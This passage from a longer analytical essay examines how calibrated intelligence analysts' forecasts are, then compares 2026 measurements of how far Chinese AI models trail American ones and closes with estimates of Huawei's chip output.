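In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about national security officials. He surveyed 1,894 of them between 2015 and 2023 at four institutions that train senior officers and civilians, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. They came from more than forty countries, and almost three-quarters were serving military personnel. Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each one was true, for a total of 63,130 judgements across the survey. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

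When the officials gave statements a 90% chance of being true, about 57% were true. When they gave 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score, which measures the squared error of their estimates, was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. If 57% of a set of statements are true, answering 90% for each gives an average squared error of 0.35, while answering 50% gives 0.25. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about everything.

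The officials also tended to believe what a question suggested. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The average answers to such pairs should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. An agency that asks only whether a rival is building a weapon may therefore get a higher probability than one that also asks what else the evidence could mean. Friedman gives the example of the aluminium tubes that Iraq imported before the 2003 war. American analysts concluded that the tubes were for enriching uranium, but they were for conventional rockets.

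### Why both findings can be true

The Canadian analysts chose what to forecast, worked on it as part of their jobs, and had colleagues and managers review it. Friedman's officials answered somebody else's questions in a single sitting, and many of them were not intelligence analysts. He says his results measure the officials' intuition and do not reflect real-world judgements.

The difficulty of the questions also affects how overconfident analysts can be. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, wrote in an account of the Canadian study that it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. An analyst who is right 94% of the time can be overconfident by at most 6 percentage points on average. The Canadian analysts were more underconfident about their harder forecasts, which counts against this explanation, but even those forecasts were very good.

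Friedman's data do not support explaining the difference by subject, although many of his questions compared quantities and many Canadian forecasts concerned decisions. He also asked for 2,546 forecasts of future events, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022, and the officials were even more overconfident about those. The comparison is rough because he could not make the two sets of questions equally difficult.

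Friedman advises people to treat something they think likely as closer to 60% than 90%. That would have made most of his officials' forecasts more accurate but the Canadian analysts' forecasts less accurate. If events the analysts put at 75% happened 90% of the time, their average squared error on those forecasts was about 0.11. Moving the forecasts to 60% would have raised the error to 0.18, while moving them to 90% would have lowered it to 0.09. An agency therefore needs its own record before it corrects its forecasts, and Mandel and Barnes likewise warn against copying their correction without one.

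### Ranges for quantities

The evidence of overconfidence is more consistent when people estimate quantities. Experimenters usually ask for a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, have each person give a range they are 90% sure contains it, and count how many ranges do. Moore and Healy report in *Trouble With Overconfidence* that such ranges contain the true answer less than half the time.

Intelligence analysts make the same mistake. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian analysts on city populations before and after a training course. The analysts judged whether statements such as "New York had more people than Tokyo in 2020" were true, and said how sure they were. They also gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Averaged over the two tests, their confidence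 on the true-or-false questions was 12 percentage points too low. Their 90% ranges contained the true population only about 56% of the time.

The same analysts, answering questions about the same subject, seemed too cautious on true-or-false questions and too sure of themselves when they gave ranges. The Canadian forecasts resemble the true-or-false questions, while an estimate of a rival's missiles or chips resembles the ranges. An intelligence service could therefore earn a reputation for cautious, accurate warnings and still give ranges for quantities that are much too narrow.

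If errors follow a bell curve and the ranges are centred correctly, ranges that contain the truth 56% of the time must be about 2.1 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. An analyst who put a rival's stockpile at 70 to 130 missiles would have to widen the range to 36 to 164. This is only a rough starting point for a service that has never tested its own ranges, because these analysts were estimating city populations and were not experts on most of the cities.

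In the second test, analysts tended to give slightly narrower ranges for cities they knew better, and those ranges were slightly less likely to contain the answer. Both correlations were weak (−0.11 and −0.14), but they suggest that familiarity can increase confidence faster than accuracy. This is a plausible danger for an analyst who has studied one country for years.

Professional economic forecasters get regular feedback, which missile analysts rarely do, and many of them are overconfident too. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, in which forecasters were on average 53% confident and right 23% of the time. However, Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that forecasters' stated uncertainty is about right on average for horizons of up to a year, though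 not for longer ones. The failed American forecast of Soviet missiles, made in February 1960, was for dates at least sixteen months ahead.

A single score can penalise a range both for being wide and for missing the truth, so lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the score is the width plus, if the truth lies outside, ten times the distance from the truth to the nearer end of the range. The multiplier is 2 divided by the permitted chance of a miss, here 0.2. The American forecast for mid-1961 was 140 to 200 Soviet missiles, and there were four. The forecast stated no probability, but as an 80% range it would score 60 + 10 × 136 = 1,420. A range of 0 to 200 would have scored 200, and a range of 0 to 50 would have scored 50.

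Analysts can improve a range by changing how they construct it. In a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, Haran tested a method called SPIES, in which people divide all possible values into intervals and give each a probability. The researcher then calculates the range from those probabilities. SPIES produced wider and better-calibrated ranges than asking for a range directly. People who had used it once also gave better ranges when later asked for one directly, even on an unrelated question. An analyst using SPIES in 1960 would have had to give a probability for "fewer than 20 missiles", and would have found it hard to justify zero.

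A simpler change, having people write down a range before their best guess, does not seem to improve their estimates. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* found that the order made no significant difference to accuracy in eight of nine tests. Writing the range first did not improve its calibration either.

Analysts who ask an AI model for a range can expect a similar problem. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) asked language models for the order of magnitude of various quantities, and their ranges contained the answer less often than their stated confidence implied. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tested numerical forecasts by GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were leading models in late 2025. All three models' 80%, 90% and 95% ranges contained the true value less often than those percentages, and the shortfall grew as the requested confidence rose. More reasoning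 generally helped, but it helped GPT-5.1 very little and tended to narrow its ranges without making them contain the true value more often. The companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

### Dates and quantities from the same forecasters

None of these studies compares the same analysts' estimates of dates with their estimates of quantities. That comparison would best show how much one can infer about a capability estimate from a correct date. Smith's article comes closest, because he checked the American estimates' forecasts of when new Soviet weapons would appear. The table gives four of his examples.

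| Soviet weapon | Year of estimate | Expected date | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet medium bomber | 1950 | 1952 | 1954 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1954 | About 1963, or 1960 at the earliest | 1960 |
| Anti-missile system | 1959 | 1963–1966 | 1968 |
| New missile submarine | 1965 | 1967–1968 | 1968 |

Smith believed that the agencies had forecast every important Soviet weapon for fifteen or twenty years, and that when they got the date wrong they usually set it too early. His examples support the second claim only weakly, since the main forecast date for the intercontinental missile was three years too late. He also chose the examples himself, to defend his own office. He was much less proud of the estimates of weapon numbers. He called projecting these numbers "the most precarious of all estimative exercises", especially more than two or three years ahead, and said that some estimates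 had been too high, some too low and some about right.

In 1965 the analysts correctly forecast when a new Soviet submarine would appear, but modestly underestimated its capability. They had no hard evidence of the submarine and inferred it from what the Soviet Union would need. They expected each boat to carry perhaps 6 to 12 missiles with a range of about 1,000 nautical miles. The submarine had 16 launch tubes, and the Americans later estimated the missile's range at 1,300 nautical miles. This error was far smaller than the one about intercontinental missiles in 1960.

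In Kelly and Mandel's study, analysts' improvement on the true-or-false questions after training was not significantly correlated with their improvement on the ranges (−0.10). This is consistent with the two being separate skills, but the evidence is slight and indirect. It compares how much analysts improved, not how good they were at each task, so it cannot replace the correlation of 0.3 assumed in the earlier example about warheads.

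A direct test would not be difficult to design. Each analyst could give a window for when a company will release a product and a range for its score on a fixed benchmark, both with 80% confidence. After a few dozen releases by different companies, researchers could check whether the analysts who were closer on the dates were also closer on the scores. They would have to include analysts with different kinds of access, since someone with a good source on release schedules may know nothing about performance.

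### Words, grades and competing hypotheses

Vague words about probability have frustrated presidents as well as analysts. *Value of precision* reports that President Kennedy resented his military advisers' failure to express their doubts more clearly before a disastrous decision. Smith, following Sherman Kent, took "probably" to mean a chance of about 60 or 65%, but he admitted that senior readers ignored such qualifications and called an estimate completely wrong if something "probable" didn't happen.

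The United States and Britain now assign numerical ranges to the words their intelligence analysts use for probability. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 defines "likely" as 55 to 80% and "almost certain" as 95 to 99%. The British probability yardstick defines "likely" as about 55 to 75% and leaves gaps between neighbouring terms so that analysts have to choose one.

A shared definition makes a judgement easier to score but doesn't make it accurate. Friedman asked some of the officials in his study to answer using terms from American guidance instead of percentages. Statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time.

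The American rules also separate the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, which depends on the quality of the evidence. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Confidence can also differ between judgements in the same report. An analyst could have high confidence in an attack date from an intercepted order, and low confidence in a missile count based on factory floor space. Stating both confidence levels would help readers, since a single "high confidence" at the top of the report might seem to cover the missile count as well.

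These scales apply most naturally to statements that are either true or false. If an analyst writes that a rival "probably has 200 missiles", the reader can't tell whether 170 would make the statement wrong. An interval estimate avoids this ambiguity.

NATO countries use another scale to grade incoming reports. A letter from A to F rates the source's reliability, and a number from 1 to 6 rates the information's credibility, judged partly by whether other reports confirm it. An unreliable source can deliver a credible report, and the reverse. But a single letter for a source's whole record can hide differences between subjects. The railway official might earn an A for his excellent reports on troop movements and keep it when he passes on gossip about warheads. A separate letter for each subject would be more informative, if the source has reported on each often enough to be graded.

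Intelligence services also teach structured methods of reasoning. In one of the best known, analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists several explanations, compares each piece of evidence with all of them, and favours the one the evidence contradicts least. This might have led American analysts in August 1964 to consider whether the uranium plant at Lanzhou was already working. They would still have had to decide how much weight to give that possibility, and analysts who are sure a hypothesis is false may not list it. Kelly and Mandel note that few of the techniques analysts learn have been rigorously tested.

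Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, tested a short lesson in how to organise information about probabilities on 43 analysts. The lesson made their probability judgements more coherent. Judgements are coherent when they fit together, for example when the chances of two mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes add up to 100%, but coherent judgements can still be wrong.

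### What training changed

Very short training can reduce overconfidence. Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read a description of how overconfident earlier groups had been, while 643 others went straight to the questions. Reading it took about two minutes. Those who read it had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), almost entirely because they gave less extreme answers. They still did worse than someone who always answers 50%.

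*Developing expert political judgment* found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence agencies. The training covered more than how confident to be, and the participants forecast real events.

The commercial course that Kelly and Mandel tested takes three to four hours. Trainees take repeated quizzes with feedback, and they imagine that an answer is wrong and explain why. They also compare each answer with a bet. A trainee who says she is 90% sure of a range chooses between winning $1,000 if the truth lies inside it and winning $1,000 on a wheel spin with a 90% chance of success. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 90% sure and should widen the range.

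After the course, the analysts' ranges were much better calibrated. But on the true-or-false questions, where they were already underconfident, they became even more underconfident. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course taught analysts to be less confident in general but did not teach them to recognise when they were likely to be right. The study had no comparison group that skipped the course, but it seems unlikely that taking a second test would by itself produce this pattern.

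A service that gave such a course to all its analysts might therefore get better estimates of missile numbers but weaker warnings of attack. It could avoid weakening the warnings by first scoring the two kinds of judgement separately, then training analysts to widen the ranges in their estimates without telling them to doubt every warning. This need not take long, since Friedman's whole procedure, including individual feedback, took about twenty minutes for each group.

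## Tests of rivals' AI models and the size of the gap

Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their best AI models, the numbers that training produces. Foreign analysts can therefore download the models and test them, as analysts in 1960 could not do with Soviet missiles. Even so, measurements in 2026 of how far the leading Chinese models trailed the best American ones ranged from about two to eight months, and some reports said the gap had almost closed. American officials and company heads use such figures to argue about whether the United States is far enough ahead to slow its own AI development.

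### Turning scores into months

To measure a capability lag, an analyst chooses a level of performance, finds the date on which each side first reached it, and subtracts. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, does this with a simple formula:

lag = D − T

D is the lagging model's release date, and T is the earliest date on which a leading company released a model that scored at least as high.

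Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a score usually falls between those of two earlier models. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6 on the research organisation Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scores 153.5. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro puts Kimi K2.6 about five months behind, which is probably too short, and counting from GPT-5 puts it more than eight months behind, which is probably too long. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* instead fits a trend line to each side's models and measures the distance between the lines.

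That requires a single scale for models that have taken different tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, borrows a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The model solves the task with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. It then converts the abilities to points, and each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success on a task by ten.

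### What testers found in 2026

On 1 May CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points overall, roughly the level of GPT-5, which was eight months old. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. These scores imply that on a task DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

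DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI reproduced one of those results, so the disagreement seems to come mostly from the choice of tests. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them used non-public tasks.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. The models tried 70 short tasks five times each. They also tried to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step sequence that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute estimated that recent open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

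The range of four to seven months describes only one model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but it did worse on the network than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the model with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 on hacking. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. The table compares the lags for both Chinese models. Where a tester named only an equivalent American model, the lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

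| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | About 2 months | 2 months or less, for coding |
| Artificial Analysis index, calculated by yaroslavvb | – | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | – | About 4 months |
| CAISI, all fields | About 8 months | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |

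In CAISI's tests, the overall lag was eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2, but a change in the tests may explain part of the difference. The benchmark results CAISI listed for GLM-5.2 did not include abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest fields.

Epoch AI measured a lag of four months between open and closed models on its general index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model then available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Epoch counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulations that resampled the benchmark scores. The lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the leading model's.

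Epoch's 5% rule makes the lag look shorter when the scores are less certain, because an open model then counts as having caught up more easily. The same comparison showed open models trailing by an average of 8 points on the index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch's data therefore support a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on how the lag is defined.

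Most later measurements are closer to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, gives a gap of about seven months in September for a test on assembling IKEA furniture, and six to seven months in October for hacking. The October figure is for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

Testers do not always estimate a model's lag in months. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published by the British and American institutes in July 2026, reported that Moonshot's newest model was well behind the American leaders. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A second test asked for working attacks on 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the leaders did so for about 20 flaws. The institutes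 could base their estimate of Kimi K3's overall level only on the second test, so they gave the estimate a wide margin of error and, probably wisely, did not convert it into months.

### Why the lags disagree

The choice of tasks explains much of the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97% on each of CAISI's three sets of high-school competition mathematics, slightly better than Opus 4.6. On rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. An analyst might conclude that the gap had closed after testing only mathematics, but would think it was large after testing only program rewriting. CAISI gave its five fields equal weight, which is a reasonable default, but nobody can say that abstract reasoning matters exactly as much as hacking.

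CAISI gave DeepSeek's score a margin of 28 points either way. The American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or roughly 54 points a month, so 28 points is about half a month of progress. Replacing CAISI's benchmarks with DeepSeek's changed the estimated gap by six months. The published margin therefore covers only a small part of the uncertainty.

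Public tests probably overstate how capable open models are. Epoch notes that these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four-month gap gives the eight months that CAISI measured for DeepSeek, though the agreement may be partly luck. Private tests may err in the other direction, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running the Chinese models on cloud servers it controlled.

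Some reports measure the gap in scores instead of time. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, October 2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind. On the benchmark LiveBench, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Converting that 2.3-point gap into months requires knowing how quickly the leaders' scores were rising. If they were gaining half a point a month, the gap would be nearly five months, but at two points a month it would be about five weeks.

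Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) describes a similar result from Stanford's AI Index. According to Stanford, Anthropic's top model led by 2.7% in March, and the US and China had traded the lead several times since early 2025. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American. Both can be true if they measure different things, but they give very different pictures of the competition.

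The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. For open models, it found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The two figures differ probably partly because American companies, including Meta, released some of the best open models in those years. Some Chinese companies also keep models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max. In 2026 the leading open models have mostly been Chinese, so people often treat the lag for open models as the lag for Chinese ones.

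Testers usually give every model the same number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, but the price of a token varies widely between models. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts won't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, but on tasks that it sometimes solves, giving each model the same budget in dollars would make the gap look smaller.

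### Imitation and unreleased models

Part of Chinese companies' progress may have come from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives this in its headline as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak hacking results. A distilled model might do better on the kinds of task its developers copied than on new ones, which would fit the difference between public and private test results. But concentrating on public benchmarks would produce the same difference without any copying, so the test results are only weak evidence of distillation.

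Distillation also makes it harder to judge a rival's own ability from the lag. A company that stays six months behind by copying is good at following, but it might progress more slowly if it had to develop the methods itself. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the gap could grow to nine months, from the three to six that Mozilla had estimated in September, because of better American defences against distillation and tighter control of Chinese companies' access to rented chips. If this forecast proves right, the effects of the two causes will be hard to separate because they occurred at about the same time. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on distillation.

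None of these measurements covers unreleased models. Epoch lists a mathematical research system at Google DeepMind as unreleased and gives it no score. Epoch also warns that leading American companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons, which would make the true gap larger than measured.

The correction depends on how long each side waits before releasing a model:

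true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the measured lag is six months. If the American company used its model internally for four months before release and the Chinese company released its own after one month, the true lag was nine months. If the delays were the other way round, the true lag was three months. Outsiders rarely know either delay, even if they predict both release dates correctly.

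American companies probably hold back more than Chinese companies at the moment, as is usually assumed, because many Chinese companies compete by giving their models away. But a Chinese company that built an unusually dangerous or valuable model might well keep it private, or the government might make it do so. Benchmarks would not reflect that model until somebody released or leaked it.

### Uncertain scores even with full access

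Testers with direct access to a model can still get different results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without an instruction that Z.ai had written for such tests. On the Chrome test, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint assessment of 23 July. The difference is small, but nearly three times CAISI's stated standard error.

The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, also affects the score. CAISI tends to get lower scores than other testers on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems for models to fix. CAISI thinks the likely reasons are differences in the instructions, the harness and the number of tokens each model may use.

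A standard harness is fairer for comparing models, because every model works under the same conditions. A harness built for one model better shows what that model can do with good supporting software, which is what an opponent would face. UK AISI thinks its tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Analysts who test a rival's model with a standard harness, but their own country's model with its developer's software, will exaggerate their country's lead.

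Results also vary from one attempt to the next. Kimi K3 got only about halfway through the simulated network attack on average, but UK AISI and CAISI report that it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The two most successful closed models did so in six and seven of ten. Ten attempts are too few to estimate Kimi K3's success rate precisely, since one success is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. An attacker who can keep trying may care more about the best attempt than the average.

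Testers may not know why a model failed, either. When a model got stuck on the network, UK AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to carry out a long plan. The difference matters for a forecast because better supporting software might fix the second problem without a new model. A foreign agency that had stolen a closed model and could run any test it liked would face the same difficulties.

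### How large a lead is enough

Amodei's proposal to slow frontier AI depends on the size of America's lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Qian quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of authoritarian countries, chiefly China, or projects that have not slowed will overtake them. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible", to leave room to slow down safely.

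The logic is sound if Chinese companies keep their pace. If American companies halved their speed, a lead of eight months would last sixteen, and a lead of four months would last eight. Choosing between Epoch's and CAISI's figures would therefore change the time available by a factor of two.

If Chinese companies rely partly on copying American models, they could still copy the existing ones during an American slowdown, but would have less to copy once they caught up. A slowdown might therefore end the American lead about as quickly as Amodei fears without giving China a large lead of its own. How much this matters depends on how well Chinese companies could do without copying, which the benchmarks do not measure.

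Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that nobody has said how large a lead is enough. Several people in Washington told her that the United States should restrict China further so that it would be more comfortable slowing its own AI development. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, none of them had a clear answer. She concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", which can always justify delaying the slowdown again. Companies would also widen the lead partly by speeding up American AI, which is what the slowdown is supposed to prevent.

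Qian thinks the fear persists, even though benchmarks consistently show China behind, because of weak evidence about other Chinese strengths. People mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and single examples for the whole picture. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry consumes almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Reports of prominent researchers returning to China also suggest Chinese strength, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

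She is persuasive about the missing threshold. Her case against China's other advantages is strongest for a slowdown of months, because China could not turn power stations or returning researchers into a lead that quickly. Those advantages could matter much more over five or ten years, so her argument is less reassuring to someone who thinks a slowdown must last that long. She also relies heavily on benchmarks, which do not cover unreleased models.

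An official could answer her question by stating what the extra time is for. Suppose the safety work needs six months during which American companies make no progress. The official uses the various measurements to estimate a lead of about seven months, with an 80% chance that it is between four and 12. The United States would then have a little under a two-thirds chance of still being ahead after six months. To be 90% sure of staying ahead, the official would have to limit the pause to four months. Officials would disagree about these numbers, but they would know what they were disagreeing about and could judge whether another month of lead was worth what it would take to get.

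People use nearly the same estimate of China's lag in AI to support opposite policies. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that is worried about advanced AI, puts the lag at six and a half months and argues that China could not keep up without American chips and other American help. On that view, the United States has some control over its lead and more room to slow down. Sacks and 80,000 Hours disagree about what determines the gap and what would happen if it closed.

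80,000 Hours also uses the lag as a forecast, telling readers to expect whatever worries them about American AI today to come from China in about six months. The measurements do not quite support this, because they show how long Chinese models took to reach levels that American models had already passed, and progress may be uneven. UK AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, made in April 2026. Until an open model matches them, we know only that the lag at that level is at least as long as the time since then.

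### The missile gap as a comparison

The missile gap is an obvious comparison for anyone who suspects that Americans exaggerate the Chinese threat. Emery-Xu and colleagues used the missile gap to illustrate their model of technology races. The language of the period has also returned. According to 80,000 Hours, the investor Marc Andreessen described DeepSeek's breakthrough as AI's Sputnik moment.

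Readers of the 1957 missile estimate mistook a statement about capacity for a forecast, and Qian objects to a similar mistake when people treat Chinese electricity or government plans as AI capabilities. CAISI and Anthropic also have a stake in the numbers, as the armed services did. CAISI is supposed to assess international competition in AI and also help advance American leadership in the field. Anthropic would benefit commercially if restrictions weakened its Chinese competitors. Neither fact shows that CAISI's or Amodei's figures are wrong, and CAISI's decision to commit to its benchmarks in advance is a good protection against bias.

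The missile gap is a weaker comparison for the AI gap itself. The missile estimates were wrong about which side was ahead, whereas nearly all the AI measurements show the United States ahead and differ only on how far. Testers have also run the Chinese models directly, which is closer to examining a captured tank than to guessing at missile production from speeches and factory capacity. An error as large as the one in the 1960 missile forecast seems very unlikely for the models that Chinese companies have released.

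An error like the missile gap is more likely for unreleased models, or for forecasts of what China will build in the next few years, because analysts have to infer results mostly from chips, money and stated plans. The missile gap is a good reason to ask for direct evidence before accepting a frightening estimate. But it does not show that the estimate is too high, since the same American agencies underestimated China's ability to enrich uranium a few years later.

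## Case reports on Chinese chips and AI models

American agencies classify their estimates of Chinese chips and AI models, so nobody outside government can compare them with what China later produced. Historians have made that comparison for the missile estimates. For Chinese chips and AI, outsiders have to rely on officials' public statements, private analysts' figures, and reports that officials were surprised. Surprise is only indirect evidence of a bad estimate, because the agencies may have given a correct warning that the official never read.

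### Huawei's 7-nanometre chip

At the end of August 2023, the Chinese company Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer. The term "7-nanometre" names a generation of manufacturing technology, and lower numbers mean more transistors fit on a chip. The United States had restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in October 2022, partly to prevent China from producing such chips.

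Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, told a House hearing in September 2023 that there was no evidence that China could make 7-nanometre chips "at scale", according to the South China Morning Post's *China's adoption of AI isn't as great as Washington fears*. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from early 2025 that relies heavily on anonymous industry sources, dates SMIC's first 7-nanometre production to July 2021. By the time of the report, SMIC was processing about 20,000 7-nanometre wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month. Most people would call that scale, but it doesn't show what SMIC could produce when Raimondo spoke.

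Raimondo gave no number for "at scale" and no date by which China might reach it, so nobody can judge how accurate her statement was. Taken literally, she was describing the evidence, but listeners could easily take her statement as an estimate that China couldn't reach that scale.

The phone was also weak evidence about AI chips. Defects occur at random across a wafer, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one. According to CSIS, 50 to 70% of SMIC's phone processors worked, but only about 20% of the much larger chips it made for AI did.

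On the day Raimondo testified, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding told a Senate committee that American analysts were overestimating China's ability to deploy AI. He cited China's slow adoption of cloud computing and industrial software, and noted that ChatGPT outperformed Chinese models even on questions in Chinese.

American officials more clearly misjudged an American company, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. The rules of October 2022 banned sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections between chips. Officials thought that Chinese customers would be left with the V100, a chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would need years to develop one that stayed just within the limits. But Nvidia could slow the connections on its finished A100 chips by blowing tiny fuses, and it was soon selling these in China as the A800. Former officials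 told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't change the rules until October 2023. In the meantime, Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, bought A800s and the newer H800s in very large numbers.

### How many AI chips Huawei made

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary of commerce, told Congress that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend AI chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. This was an upper limit, but Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that the company would be able to make "just 200,000". Kessler also warned against a false sense of security, because China was catching up quickly.

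Most private estimates were much higher. A month earlier, TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) had reported Mizuho Securities' forecast. Epoch AI has since compared estimates from the brokerage Bernstein, the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, Bloomberg and the Commerce Department, and added its own.

| Estimate | Ascend chips in 2025 | What it counts |
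|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | At most 200,000 | Production capacity, possibly only within China |
| Bloomberg | About 300,000 | 910C only |
| Mizuho | 700,000 | 910A, 910B and 910C |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 350,000 910B and 350,000 910C |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 152,000 910B and 653,000 910C |
| Epoch AI | About 800,000 | 200,000 910B and 600,000 910C |

Each 910C contains two of the 910B's dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, so the gap between the estimates depends on the unit. SemiAnalysis' total is 15% higher than Bernstein's in chips and 39% higher in dies.

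The Commerce Department's count may have excluded chips made with dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million dies for Huawei, which ordered them through shell companies in breach of American export controls. That is enough for a million 910Cs, but only about 75% survive assembly, which leaves 750,000. Huawei could therefore have shipped hundreds of thousands of chips without using any dies from SMIC.

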